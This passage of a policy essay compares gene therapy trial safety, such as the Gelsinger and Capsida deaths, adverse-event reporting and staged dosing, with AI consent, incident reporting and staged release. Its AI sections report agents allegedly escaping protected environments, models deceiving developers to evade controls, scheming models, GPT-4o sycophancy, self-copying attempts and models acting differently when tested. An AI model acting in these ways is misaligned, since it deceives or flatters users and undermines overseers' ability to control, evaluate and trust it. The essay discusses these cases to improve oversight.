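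When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers defended it. They said that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that a university ethics committee had reviewed the plan. They also argued that the public needed to know how easily someone with worse motives could do the same.

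The first argument has some force. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Experiments in which participants know that the AI is trying to persuade them can evidently give very different results. But the researchers supplied the chatbot to participants, so they did not have to deceive strangers on a public forum. People can also agree in advance to take part in a study whose exact purpose they will learn only at the end.

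Knowing who took part also makes it possible to undo the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for conspiracy theories to some participants, and found that a later correction reversed the effect. The Zurich team could not have corrected everyone, because anybody can read a Reddit thread without leaving a trace. A correction also would not have addressed the whole wrong, because some people may have shared painful experiences of their own in reply to an invented rape survivor.

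The researchers' appeal to the ethics committee is the weakest part of their defence. According to the university, the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and given non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules. The moderators said the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee, much as the Penn investigators changed their protocol without telling theirs. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It at first declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

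Ethics review should carry over from gene therapy to AI companies' experiments on users, provided that reviewers can refuse permission and researchers must return to them when the plan changes. American rules on human research apply only to studies with federal funding or on products such as new drugs. *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (Gelsinger and Shamoo, 2008) estimated that 30% of studies fell outside these rules. An AI company that tests a more affectionate chatbot on its own customers would generally fall outside them too. Companies run such tests too often for a committee to review every change of wording, but it could review those that deceive people, involve minors, or aim to change what users believe or how attached they become.

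### Bystanders

A volunteer's consent can justify a risk because the volunteer is the one who bears it. Nobody can accept a risk on a neighbour's behalf, so even a billion users clicking "accept" do not consent for anyone else. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, nobody could opt out of the danger.

Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a technology for all the others, including people it might save. Societies make decisions about power stations and air traffic collectively, without asking each person to consent. Those who disagree have to live with the result, so the decision needs a fair procedure.

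Genetic research faced this problem early, because a laboratory might release an altered organism into its neighbourhood. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the residents recommended allowing the work under stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The council made these safeguards law in February 1977.

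The Cambridge arrangement combined deliberation by citizens with a decision by elected representatives, which are often proposed separately for AI. Members of a citizens' assembly, who are usually chosen by lot, can come to understand the risks well because they have weeks to question experts and one another. But nobody elected them, and a government can ignore them. A legislature has the authority to bind people who disagree, and voters can remove its members, but legislators are often short of time and exposed to lobbying. It makes sense for an assembly to work out what risks informed people would accept and for a legislature to decide. Neither can represent people abroad, who would share many of the risks of a frontier model but have no vote in the country that made it. Treaties could partly make up for this.

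Published risk reports, however good, disclose risks without obtaining consent, because their readers have no power to refuse. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. This is useful because outsiders can then challenge the assessment. But a developer that writes only that its model "may" pose a risk tells readers little, as did the investigators who wrote "you may or may not benefit" in their consent forms. A useful report would describe the failures that testers saw, how often they saw them, and what remains unexplained.

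Opinion polls give people even less say. Respondents answer a few questions, often on a subject they have not studied, and nobody asks them to approve a particular risk or promises to stop if they object. If a poll found that most people welcome AI, that would not entitle a company to endanger the rest. Nor would a finding that most people fear AI amount to a ban, though either result could give legislators a reason to take up the question.

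## Reporting harm and following it up

Investigators can warn volunteers only about harms they know of, and many harms happen in other teams' trials. In 1999, an American gene therapy team whose patient fell seriously ill usually had to tell two federal agencies, the FDA and the NIH. The FDA could stop the trial, but by law it had to keep the report confidential. Reports to the NIH were public, so other investigators, ethics committees and possible volunteers could learn from them, although the NIH had no power to stop a trial. After Jesse Gelsinger died, the NIH discovered that it had never received most of the reports that teams were required to send it.

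### 39 reports out of 691

In October 1999 the NIH asked about 70 investigators whose methods resembled the Penn team's for their safety data. The answers covered 691 serious adverse events in 93 adenovirus trials, according to The Cancer Letter (2000). Investigators had reported only 39 of these to the NIH on time, less than 6%. Senator Bill Frist, who held a hearing in February 2000, called the other 652 late or missing reports "inexcusable". By March the NIH had raised the total to 970, as California Healthline's *Human Trials* reported.

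The totals overstate the harm done by gene therapy, because a serious adverse event is a death, a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay or a similar harm during a trial, whatever its cause, and many of these volunteers had advanced cancer. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000), 85 of the 970 events were serious, unexpected and possibly connected with the gene transfer, and one, Gelsinger's death, was definitely connected. Patterson told the senators that most of the unreported events came from the patient's disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the vector such as fever. California Healthline was therefore wrong to describe all 691 as "resulting from gene therapy". But investigators usually judged the cause of harm in their own trials, and many of the late reports contained no explanation of why a patient had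 died.

Under-reporting on this scale can hide a common harm. Suppose a vector seriously injures 1 patient in 50, and investigators report 39 of every 691 injuries. The apparent rate is then 1/50 × 39/691, or about 1 in 890. The NIH's review of adenovirus trials covered roughly 1,200 people. In a group that size, the vector would injure about 24 people, and the NIH could expect to hear about one or two of them. If every injury had the same independent chance of reaching the NIH, the chance that it heard of none would be about one in four. Real reporting is less random. Investigators reported Gelsinger's death at once, and they were presumably more likely to overlook an abnormal liver test in a patient who already had liver cancer.

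### What the FDA already had

The two agencies had asked for different things.

| | NIH | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | The investigator | The trial's sponsor |
| What they had to report quickly | Every serious event, whatever its cause | Serious events that were unexpected and associated with the product |
| Deadline | "Immediately", with no number of days | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 |
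| Who could read the report | Anyone | FDA staff, with few exceptions |

In March 2000 Jay Siegel, a senior FDA official, said the agency had received all the necessary reports in time, Seachrist reported in BioWorld. William Raub told the Senate in May that a joint FDA and NIH analysis had confirmed this (*Statement by William F. Raub, Ph.D*, 2000). Neither official gave a number. If the classification of the 970 events was right, the FDA's rule required quick reports of only about 85 and let sponsors put the rest in their annual reports. So the quick reports that the FDA required and received probably covered less than a tenth of the events.

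Raub's assurance covered only harm to patients, and in the same testimony he criticised Penn for failing to report some of its animal results promptly. Reporting harm also did not guarantee that the FDA would act. The agency had learned of liver damage in the Penn trial in 1998 and let the next volunteer go ahead. According to California Healthline, FDA officials told the senators they had been short of staff and had relied on scientists' written reports instead of inspecting the trial.

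The missing reports therefore limited the FDA's power over individual trials less than they limited what everyone else could learn. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA privately contacted other sponsors who were putting adenovirus into patients' blood vessels, asked whether they had seen clotting or liver problems, and told them to add a warning to their consent forms. In October it put on hold two other trials that sent high doses to the liver. But someone deciding whether to join a trial could not look up what the FDA knew.

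Lurie (2000) argued in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study* that the dispute over reporting to the NIH missed the real issue, the FDA's failure to disclose what it received. He had a good point. Congress could have changed the confidentiality law, and giving one agency both the reports and a duty to publish them would have been simpler than splitting those roles between two agencies.

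### Why investigators did not report

Some researchers said they thought the NIH's requirement had ended when the RAC lost its power to approve trials. Careful readers are unlikely to have made that mistake, because the NIH restated the requirement in a letter to everyone who registered a trial. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, gave the senators a simpler explanation, that researchers no longer took the RAC seriously. Patterson replied, correctly, that the requirement came from the NIH and had never depended on the RAC's powers. Walters may still have been right about how researchers behaved, since people easily neglect a requirement when the body behind it appears to have lost authority.

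Financial interests also discouraged openness. Several sponsors had marked their reports confidential. The RAC objected at its meeting of 2–3 September 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died, declaring that adverse event reports "shall not be designated as confidential, either in whole or in part". Some researchers admitted that publicity about deaths and illnesses could "shake investor confidence in a gene therapy company" even when the genes had not caused them. Companies later made the more defensible argument that competitors could use the reports to work out how far a trial had got and how patients responded to each dose.

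Investigators also had honest doubts about whether the treatment had caused the harm. In one trial of a gene treatment for lung cancer, 38 of the 48 patients died. Reviewers at first considered three of the deaths possibly related to the treatment, but after a closer look they no longer considered any of them so. A doctor who expects most patients to die of cancer may see little use in reporting each death. But Jay Greenblatt, the RAC member who described this trial, explained that doctors often cannot tell whether a treatment caused an event until they have seen several similar ones. Uncertainty about the cause is therefore a good reason to report an event, because a small trial may have only one such case.

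Finally, investigators had little reason to fear punishment for failing to report on time. Withdrawing an institution's funding over a late form was so severe a penalty that few people can have expected it. Even after the NIH discovered the 652 missing reports, it responded mainly with letters, telephone calls and visits, which Raub described as neither investigations nor audits.

### When there are too many reports

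After the scandal, investigators sent 301 reports to the NIH in the first six weeks of 2000, compared with 103 in all of 1999. Thirty-five were about serious, unexpected events possibly linked to the treatment, and Greenblatt thought only one needed discussion at the RAC's March meeting.

That report concerned a patient with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, whose abdomen filled with fluid 15 days after a dose of a gene treatment called Allovectin-7. The investigator thought the treatment was possibly to blame but had to record the complication as "probably related" because the protocol had no category for "possibly". The biosafety committee at the University of South Florida then suspended the university's own Allovectin-7 trials, although the patient had been treated elsewhere, and asked for the safety data only afterwards. More than 300 people had received the treatment, and none had previously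 had this complication.

Several RAC members thought that so many reports would make this kind of mistake more common and the important cases harder to find. Estuardo Aguilar-Cordova, a gene therapist at Baylor College of Medicine, said that "data isn't equivalent to information" and argued that the FDA had the staff to interpret reports and the RAC did not. Others worried that the committee might share the blame for a harm if it received a report and did nothing.

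They were right that raw reports are of little use unless someone investigates them. In February 2000 the FDA learned that a laboratory had found possible traces of HIV and hepatitis C in virus stock used to treat about 20 children with cancer. The agency put the trials on hold, and by the following Monday its scientists had started their own tests. Within a week of receiving the samples, they could tell the hospitals that the stock was clean. The report alone would have left the families frightened, and without its own laboratory the FDA would have had to wait for someone else's results.

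The objection is a weaker argument for requiring less reporting. Someone has to filter the reports, and if the rules cover only unexpected events, the investigators do the filtering. Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist on the RAC, pointed out that an expected side effect can become much more common than expected. Penn's consent form had warned of liver inflammation, so another case might have seemed expected. It is better to collect routine events too, in a standard format so that a computer can count them, and save investigators' time for the unusual ones.

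### The repairs

The quickest fix was to have the FDA pass on the reports it received, as a backup. Under procedures issued in December 1999, it began notifying the NIH every week of the adverse events and protocol changes reported to it, so the NIH would soon find out even if an investigator forgot to tell it. But information from the FDA was still confidential, so the NIH had to go back to the investigator before it could publish anything specific.

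An NIH working group proposed a fuller reform in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (July 2000). It wanted the two agencies to adopt the same definitions and deadlines, and it said sponsors should not be able to call serious adverse events trade secrets. A standing group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would look for patterns across trials and report publicly every year. The working group also wanted the RAC to finish discussing a novel trial before anyone enrolled.

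Its members disagreed about how much to report. Some thought the NIH should get no reports, since the FDA already had them. Macklin, Bob Roehr and Debra Lappin wanted investigators to report every serious event electronically to one office, which would pass the report to each agency and publish it without the patient's name. They warned that the agencies might settle for less openness when making their rules match. The majority preferred to publish analysed data, because readers could easily mistake a list of cancer deaths for a list of deaths from gene therapy.

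The final rules were closer to what industry wanted. In December 2000 the NIH proposed to ask for quick reports only of serious events that were unexpected and possibly caused by the gene transfer, with the FDA's deadlines of 7 and 15 days (Federal Register (2000)). Investigators would summarise the rest once a year. The NIH also proposed not to accept claims that these reports were confidential. Most of the 38 people and organisations that commented supported the proposal, but two trade associations, four companies and two patient groups objected to giving the NIH raw reports at all. In the final version, *Office of Biotechnology Activities; Recombinant DNA Research* (2001), the NIH agreed to judge claims of confidentiality case by case and to publish genuine trade secrets only with the owner's consent. It also set up the standing group, which was to meet every three months.

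This compromise was reasonable on deadlines, because investigators now had one rule to follow instead of two and could no longer use confusion as an excuse. But it handled secrecy poorly, because a company worried about its share price could still dispute what the public was allowed to see.

Patterson had promised the first version of a public database by the end of 2000, but the NIH and FDA did not open the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System (GeMCRIS) until 2004. It let the public look up trials and let investigators report harm electronically. NIH's *Gene Transfer Adverse Event Reporting Template* (2005) had fields for both agencies' reference numbers, so officials could match the two sets of records, and separate fields for how severe an event was and what it led to. Standard answers let staff compare hundreds of trials without rereading every case.

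The public route ended in April 2019, when the NIH stopped accepting safety and annual reports on individual gene transfer trials and stopped convening the RAC to review them (NIH (2019)). The FDA still receives the reports. A separate federal law makes sponsors publish tables of serious adverse events on a government website for many later-phase trials, but not for Phase I trials, the kind in which Gelsinger died.

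Reporting rules do not guarantee that people learn of a death. Deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials became public only in July and August 2026, and an inquiry in Shanghai did not reach its findings until November. Until a death is public, doctors running similar trials elsewhere and their volunteers cannot take it into account.

### Harm that appears years later

Adverse event rules work best while investigators are still seeing the patient. The last leukaemia in the French and British trials appeared 14 years after treatment. By then, a patient might have moved house, changed doctors or grown up.

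The FDA's *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System* (June 2002) set out a plan for following patients. The agency's later guidance asks sponsors to follow people for up to 15 years if they received a vector that inserts itself into the chromosomes, and usually for up to five years if they received AAV. Fifteen years would have been just long enough to catch that last leukaemia. But many gene therapy companies don't survive that long, so a sponsor should have to arrange at the start for somebody else to take over the records.

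### What AI developers must report

AI developers have, or will soon have, reporting duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary EU code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act.

| Law | What counts as an incident | Who must hear, and when | What becomes public |
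|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, or after the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; another suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
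| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | A yearly report by the office |
| EU, AI Act and code | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, if a model led to it directly or indirectly | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay"; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No general duty to publish reports |

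California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The EU code allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

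The reporting laws in New York and California both leave out most of the harm that chatbots are accused of causing, so New York's shorter deadline, a fifth as long as California's, does not necessarily make its law stricter. Even if a court accepted everything Adam Raine's parents allege, his death would probably not be a reportable incident in either state, because nobody stole the model, it did not escape its developer's control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A similar death in the EU could qualify, because the AI Act includes deaths to which a model contributed indirectly.

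The AI agents that allegedly broke out of OpenAI's protected environments are a harder case. If they hurt nobody, California's reporting duty would apply only if they had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company itself would have to make that judgment first. Gene therapists also had to judge causes, but a sponsor did not have to decide whether a patient's death made a catastrophe more likely.

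The states have chosen secrecy rules close to the FDA's old system. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on the yearly summary. There are good reasons to hide some details, such as a user's identity or a method of attack that still works, but much less reason to hide that an incident happened, which model was involved and how the developer fixed it. Other developers need these facts to check their own models, just as gene therapists needed to know about one another's patients.

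The laws also recreate the problem of differing rules. A large developer will soon have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and partly different definitions. Macklin, Roehr and Lappin's proposal would work well here. A developer could file one electronic report, and the receiving office could forward it to every authority entitled to it. This would be much easier to set up now than after developers have spent years filing four separate reports.

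### What carries over from gene therapy

The NIH's old rule, to report every serious event whatever its cause, would not work for AI. World Health Organization estimates imply that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion AI users, that rate would mean about 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and developers would not know about most of them. The FDA's narrower test is more practical. A developer should report a death or serious injury when there is a reasonable possibility that its model contributed, without waiting for proof or for the number of victims to reach 50.

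Developers should also tell regulators how much people use their models. Gene therapists knew how many patients they had treated, so anyone with complete reports could work out how common a harm was. Two hundred reports of the same harm would mean 1 case in 5 million if a billion people had used the feature responsible, but 1 in 5,000 if only a million had. The figures would be more useful if developers broke them down by model and age group, and counted very long conversations separately. OpenAI showed that a company can produce some of this data when it estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. We can't tell from this whether the chatbot made anyone worse, but a regulator could watch whether the figure changed when OpenAI released a new model.

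Public databases cannot fill this gap. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor. Both are useful for finding examples of harm. But they miss harms that journalists never hear about, and famous companies attract more coverage than obscure ones, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is.

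Reporting near misses would also work well in AI. Some RAC members wanted to hear about even minor unexpected events, because these might be early warnings of serious ones. In AI, an early warning might be an agent that tried to copy itself and failed, or a filter that stopped working for an hour without anyone taking advantage. California's category for deceptive models covers a few near misses, and the EU code asks developers to include relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident. A broader scheme would have to reassure the people who report. American aviation has run such a scheme since the 1970s. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their reports and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to penalise them. An AI scheme could offer the same protection for honest mistakes while still allowing penalties for serious harm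 or concealment.

Whistleblowers matter because someone inside the organisation has to be willing to report harm. The nurse who resigned from the Penn trial had concerns about side effects, but Gelsinger's family learned of those concerns only after he died. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53's protection should cover anyone who works on a model, including contractors, since the person who notices a problem may well work outside risk management.

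The hardest harms to report are those that neither the user nor the developer can see. The chatbot that quietly argued with people for eight weeks shifted their views too slightly for any participant to notice and report, or for an ordinary chat log to show. The researchers found the shift only by comparing large groups. When an employer's AI model unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that a model was involved, nor the model's developer who got the job. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not even know that the employer is using it.

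To catch harm that develops slowly, gene therapy researchers kept checking on patients who felt well. Regulators could similarly pay independent researchers to follow a large group of consenting AI users, and similar people who rarely use AI, for several years. They could also ask coroners to record when a person's conversations with a chatbot appear relevant to their death, and ask employers to let auditors compare the applicants a model rejected with those it accepted.

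## Testing and releasing in stages

A report of harm comes too late for the person harmed, and it may come too late for many others if thousands have already received the product. Gene therapists limit how many people are exposed by treating one or two first and waiting to see what happens.

### The steps of a first trial in people

Researchers first test several doses in animals, usually mice and then monkeys, to find the highest dose that causes no visible harm. Ideally, they also find a dose that causes harm, so that they know which signs to look for in people. They then choose a lower starting dose for people to allow for differences between species. They treat one participant and wait long enough for any early reaction to appear before treating the next. After they have treated a small group, a monitoring board from outside the research team reviews the results and advises whether to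 raise the dose. The protocol also lists events, such as a death, that stop the trial at once, so nobody has to make that decision under pressure.

Most of these practices were familiar in 1999. The Penn investigators had animal results, six increasing dose levels, an agreed interval between volunteers, and a stopping rule that they did not follow. Since then, regulators have put more of them in writing and extended formal monitoring to early trials.

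| Step | By 1999 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Expected before any trial | The FDA published detailed advice for gene therapy in 2013 |
| Margin for the starting dose | Set case by case | In 2005 the FDA published a general method for drugs tested in healthy adults, with a default margin of at least 10 |
| One participant at a time, with a wait | Agreed trial by trial | European regulators recommended it for risky new drugs in 2007, and the FDA for gene therapy in 2015 |
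| Stopping rule | In many protocols | The FDA's 2015 advice covers what gene therapy protocols should include |
| Independent monitoring board | Usual in large, late trials | From 2000 the NIH required a monitoring plan for the early trials it funded, though not always a board |

The European advice followed a disaster in London in March 2006. Doctors gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men within minutes of one another. All six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail, though they survived. Their dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, but that margin did not protect them because human immune cells responded to the antibody in a way that the monkeys' cells did not. Waiting a few hours after dosing the first man would have spared the other five.

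### What a run of good results can rule out

Suppose a dose causes a life-threatening reaction in a fraction *p* of the people who receive it. The chance that *n* people in a row have no such reaction is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When none of the *n* people reacts, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would give this result less than 5% of the time. The largest value not ruled out, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large groups.

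| People treated with no life-threatening event | Rate that is still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 299 | 1% |

Seventeen volunteers had gone through the Penn trial without a life-threatening event before Jesse Gelsinger's infusion, but the true rate of such events could still have been about 16%, or one volunteer in six. That figure understates the possible risk at Gelsinger's dose, the highest in the trial, because only one of the 17 had received it. One good result rules out almost nothing, since even if that dose killed half the people who received it, the first volunteer would have had an even chance of surviving.

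The usual rules for raising a dose are not much more demanding. In the "3+3" design, which cancer researchers have used for decades, three people receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more people receive the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of those three has a severe reaction. A dose that badly injures one person in five passes this test 71% of the time.

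Investigators know this, so they watch for milder signs, such as changes in liver enzymes, as well as disasters. They expect harm to increase gradually with the dose. Raising the dose in stages protects people mainly when that expectation is right, and it was wrong in Gelsinger's case.

Pharma Now's *Grace Sciences' GS-100 AAV9 Therapy Selects Pivotal Dose* (2026) describes a trial in a rare inherited disease, NGLY1 deficiency, where immune reactions halted the highest-dose group and the company chose a lower dose for the decisive stage. By contrast, a Chinese trial of a gene-editing treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, moved to a higher dose. The first boy, on a low dose, made only a little of the missing protein, and the company, HuidaGene, planned to go up to about 10¹⁴ virus particles per kilogram. The fourth and last boy to join was in the high-dose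 group, and he died after a severe immune reaction that the other three had not had, according to *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

### The first child in the Capsida trial

Capsida Biotherapeutics, an American company, had designed a treatment called CAP-002 for children with a fault in the gene *STXBP1*, whose protein nerve cells need to develop and work normally. About one child in 30,000 has the disease, and most have seizures and learn slowly. The vector was an AAV. The company had altered its shell to attach to ADAM15, a protein on the lining of the brain's blood vessels, so that it could cross from the blood into the brain. The design was appealing partly because it should work at a lower dose, which ought to be safer.

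The company planned the trial cautiously. According to CenterWatch's *A Clinical Trial of CAP-002 Gene Therapy in Pediatric Patients*, about 12 children aged 18 months to seven years were to take part. Doctors would treat the first six one after another, in two dose groups. They could treat later children at the same time as each other only if the first six did well. Children with antibodies to the vector's shell could not join.

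In September 2025 a girl not yet four years old became the first to receive it, at 3.8 × 10¹³ vector genomes per kilogram. (The match with Gelsinger's 3.8 × 10¹³ is a coincidence, since his figure was a total dose of a different virus.) Monkeys had received that dose and two higher ones, up to 7.4 × 10¹³. All of them lived to the end of the study and showed no effects attributable to the drug in their hearts, nerves, blood clotting or tissues, according to 虎嗅网's *又一女童基因治疗后死亡，顶刊披露* (2026), which summarises a *New England Journal of Medicine* report published on 2 December 2026. The girl's dose was about half the highest that the monkeys had tolerated and about a third of the level at which most of the severe AAV reactions have occurred.

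Within a day she was flushed, vomiting, sleepy and trembling. On the second day she struggled to breathe, and a scan showed swelling deep in her brain. Her doctors treated her for inflammation, the most likely cause based on past experience, but fluid was leaking from blood vessels all over her body. She died about 65 hours after the infusion.

At autopsy the pathologists found injury to the lining of the smallest veins, just beyond the capillaries. They saw no invasion of immune cells, clotting in the small vessels or serious liver damage, which are the usual causes of death from AAV. Vector DNA had collected in blood vessel linings, most densely in the brain and lungs, but they detected no clear signal from it in the adjacent brain tissue. In monkeys, the same vector had reached more than 70% of the nerve cells in key parts of the brain.

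Researchers then went back to monkeys. They raised the dose, changed the drugs given beforehand to prevent a reaction, and examined the brains after three days instead of several months. 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) reports that this time they found patches of swelling, and one monkey died. Because they changed three things at once, it is unclear which change would have revealed the danger in the first study. The earlier examination may explain the difference, since swelling that comes and goes within days would leave little to find months later.

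In *Capsida's Trailblazing Moment*, Eid (2026) had already listed other gaps in the animal work. The monkeys were adults and the patient was a child, and standard safety tests concentrate on blood and liver. Eid, an inventor on patents for similar vectors, also argued that the company should have asked at the outset what ADAM15 normally does, since a decade of papers had linked it to leaky blood vessels during inflammation. A literature search takes little effort, and the autopsy did find leaky vessels. But it did not find the inflammation that Eid's explanation also required, and the trigger is still unknown. A review, *The delivery challenge of adeno-associated virus vector-based gene therapies for neurological diseases*, calls it premature to assume that other altered vectors will behave the same way.

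The steps after the infusion worked much better than the ones before it. A copy of the trial's entry in the US government's registry, *A Clinical Trial of CAP-002 Gene Therapy in Pediatric Patients*, lists the reason for the suspension as "Per protocol stopping rule was met". Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported that the company had paused voluntarily. Both can be true, because a sponsor doesn't need an order from a regulator to follow its own protocol. No second child received the vector. The company closed the trial in May 2026. It also stopped work on a Parkinson's disease trial that used the same viral shell, before anyone had been treated.

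### Why not start lower?

If Capsida had divided the highest dose that did not harm monkeys by 10, the FDA's default margin for drugs in healthy adults, the girl would have received about a fifth of the dose she did, before any adjustment for body size. She might well have lived, but she might also have gained nothing and lost her only chance of treatment, because the immune system usually destroys a second dose of AAV, as it does with the Penn vector.

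Ethical rules also make it harder to raise doses gradually in children. American rules generally forbid exposing a child to serious risk in research unless the child may benefit directly, so investigators cannot easily begin with a dose they expect to do nothing. The Penn trial enrolled adults and raised the dose 300-fold, but a trial in children has to begin near a dose that might work, which gives researchers less chance to see warning signs at lower doses. That is a reason to require better animal tests for such trials, particularly of the first days after infusion.

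Animal tests protect patients only if the people approving a trial have seen the results, and investigators do not always wait for the tests they have ordered. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai received an experimental gene-editing treatment for a brain disorder that is not usually life-threatening, and died within a week. According to 虎嗅网's *首例脑部基因编辑试验与一名6岁女孩之死* (2026), monkeys in every dose group had suffered liver damage, the researchers had no data from the animals' first month, and the hospital's ethics committee approved the trial before the toxicology report existed.

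No reasonable waiting period can catch every harm. The Capsida child died in under three days. In a trial for Rett syndrome, a girl in the high-dose group died on 20 November 2024, 15 days after her infusion, Fierce Biotech's *ASGCT* reports. Another child developed a brain tumour four years after an AAV treatment, and the tumour cells contained fragments of the vector, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026). Surgeons were able to remove the tumour. A month between participants would have revealed both deaths before anyone else was treated, but no trial can wait four years between participants.

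### How developers release a model

AI developers also work in stages, though they decide most of the details themselves. Before release, they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and ask experts to try to bypass its safeguards. Like animal studies, these tests use an artificial setting to predict what will happen in a real one. The developer may then give access to selected customers or a small share of users, and later to everyone.

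Staged testing can work as planned and still miss a fault, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it. Some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on users' approval, which is a bad guide to whether flattery is harming them.

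In practice, the first stage is often internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. The version staff use may lack safeguards that the customers' version has, and it may do far more sensitive work, including research on the next model. The researchers mainly fear that a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use that work to gain influence over its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

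Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Since then, California's SB 53 has introduced a requirement that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But developers still don't need anyone's permission before their staff start using a model.

Gene therapy trials undergo outside review before the first infusion, and regulators demand more evidence as the trials get larger. With AI, outsiders tend to learn most when a model goes on sale, by which time its developer may have been using it to write code for months. Stix and colleagues point out that regulators of pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous microbes also impose controls during research. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union and found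 that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A court might read it more narrowly, so it would be safer for legislators to write internal use into the definition.

A company's own staff make a sensible first group of users because they are few, they know the model's faults better than customers do, and the company can record everything the model does. This holds only if the model's permissions start small as well.

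### A million good conversations

The arithmetic from the Penn trial also applies to AI, with larger numbers. Suppose testers run a million conversations that represent what people will actually ask, and see no serious failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 serious failures daily.

This figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to three a day, the testers would need a billion conversations without a failure, as many as the model would have in a day of real use. Testing can therefore miss rare harms, so developers have to rely heavily on monitoring the model after release to find them.

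The bound also holds only while the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose that failures happen only in very long conversations, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the test set. The testers have then seen only 100 long conversations, and up to about 3% of such conversations could still fail. After release, people start to confide in the model, and long conversations grow to 1 in 100. The upper bound then rises from 3,000 failures a day to about 300,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Adam Raine's parents say that he came to confide in ChatGPT in this way.

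Deliberate misuse makes the calculation even less reliable. A random sample measures how often a fault turns up by chance, but an attacker searches for the fault and, once they find it, can tell thousands of others.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the bound does not apply to real use. Running more test conversations would only measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely. Testers can make detection harder by building tests from real conversations, with the users' permission, and developers can check whether behaviour changes after release. Neither method is reliable enough to make the bound valid for real use, because a tester who sees good behaviour cannot be sure that the model failed to detect the test.

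### What would an AI "dose" be?

Escalation needs something to escalate, and lawmakers and companies have suggested several counterparts to the count of virus particles.

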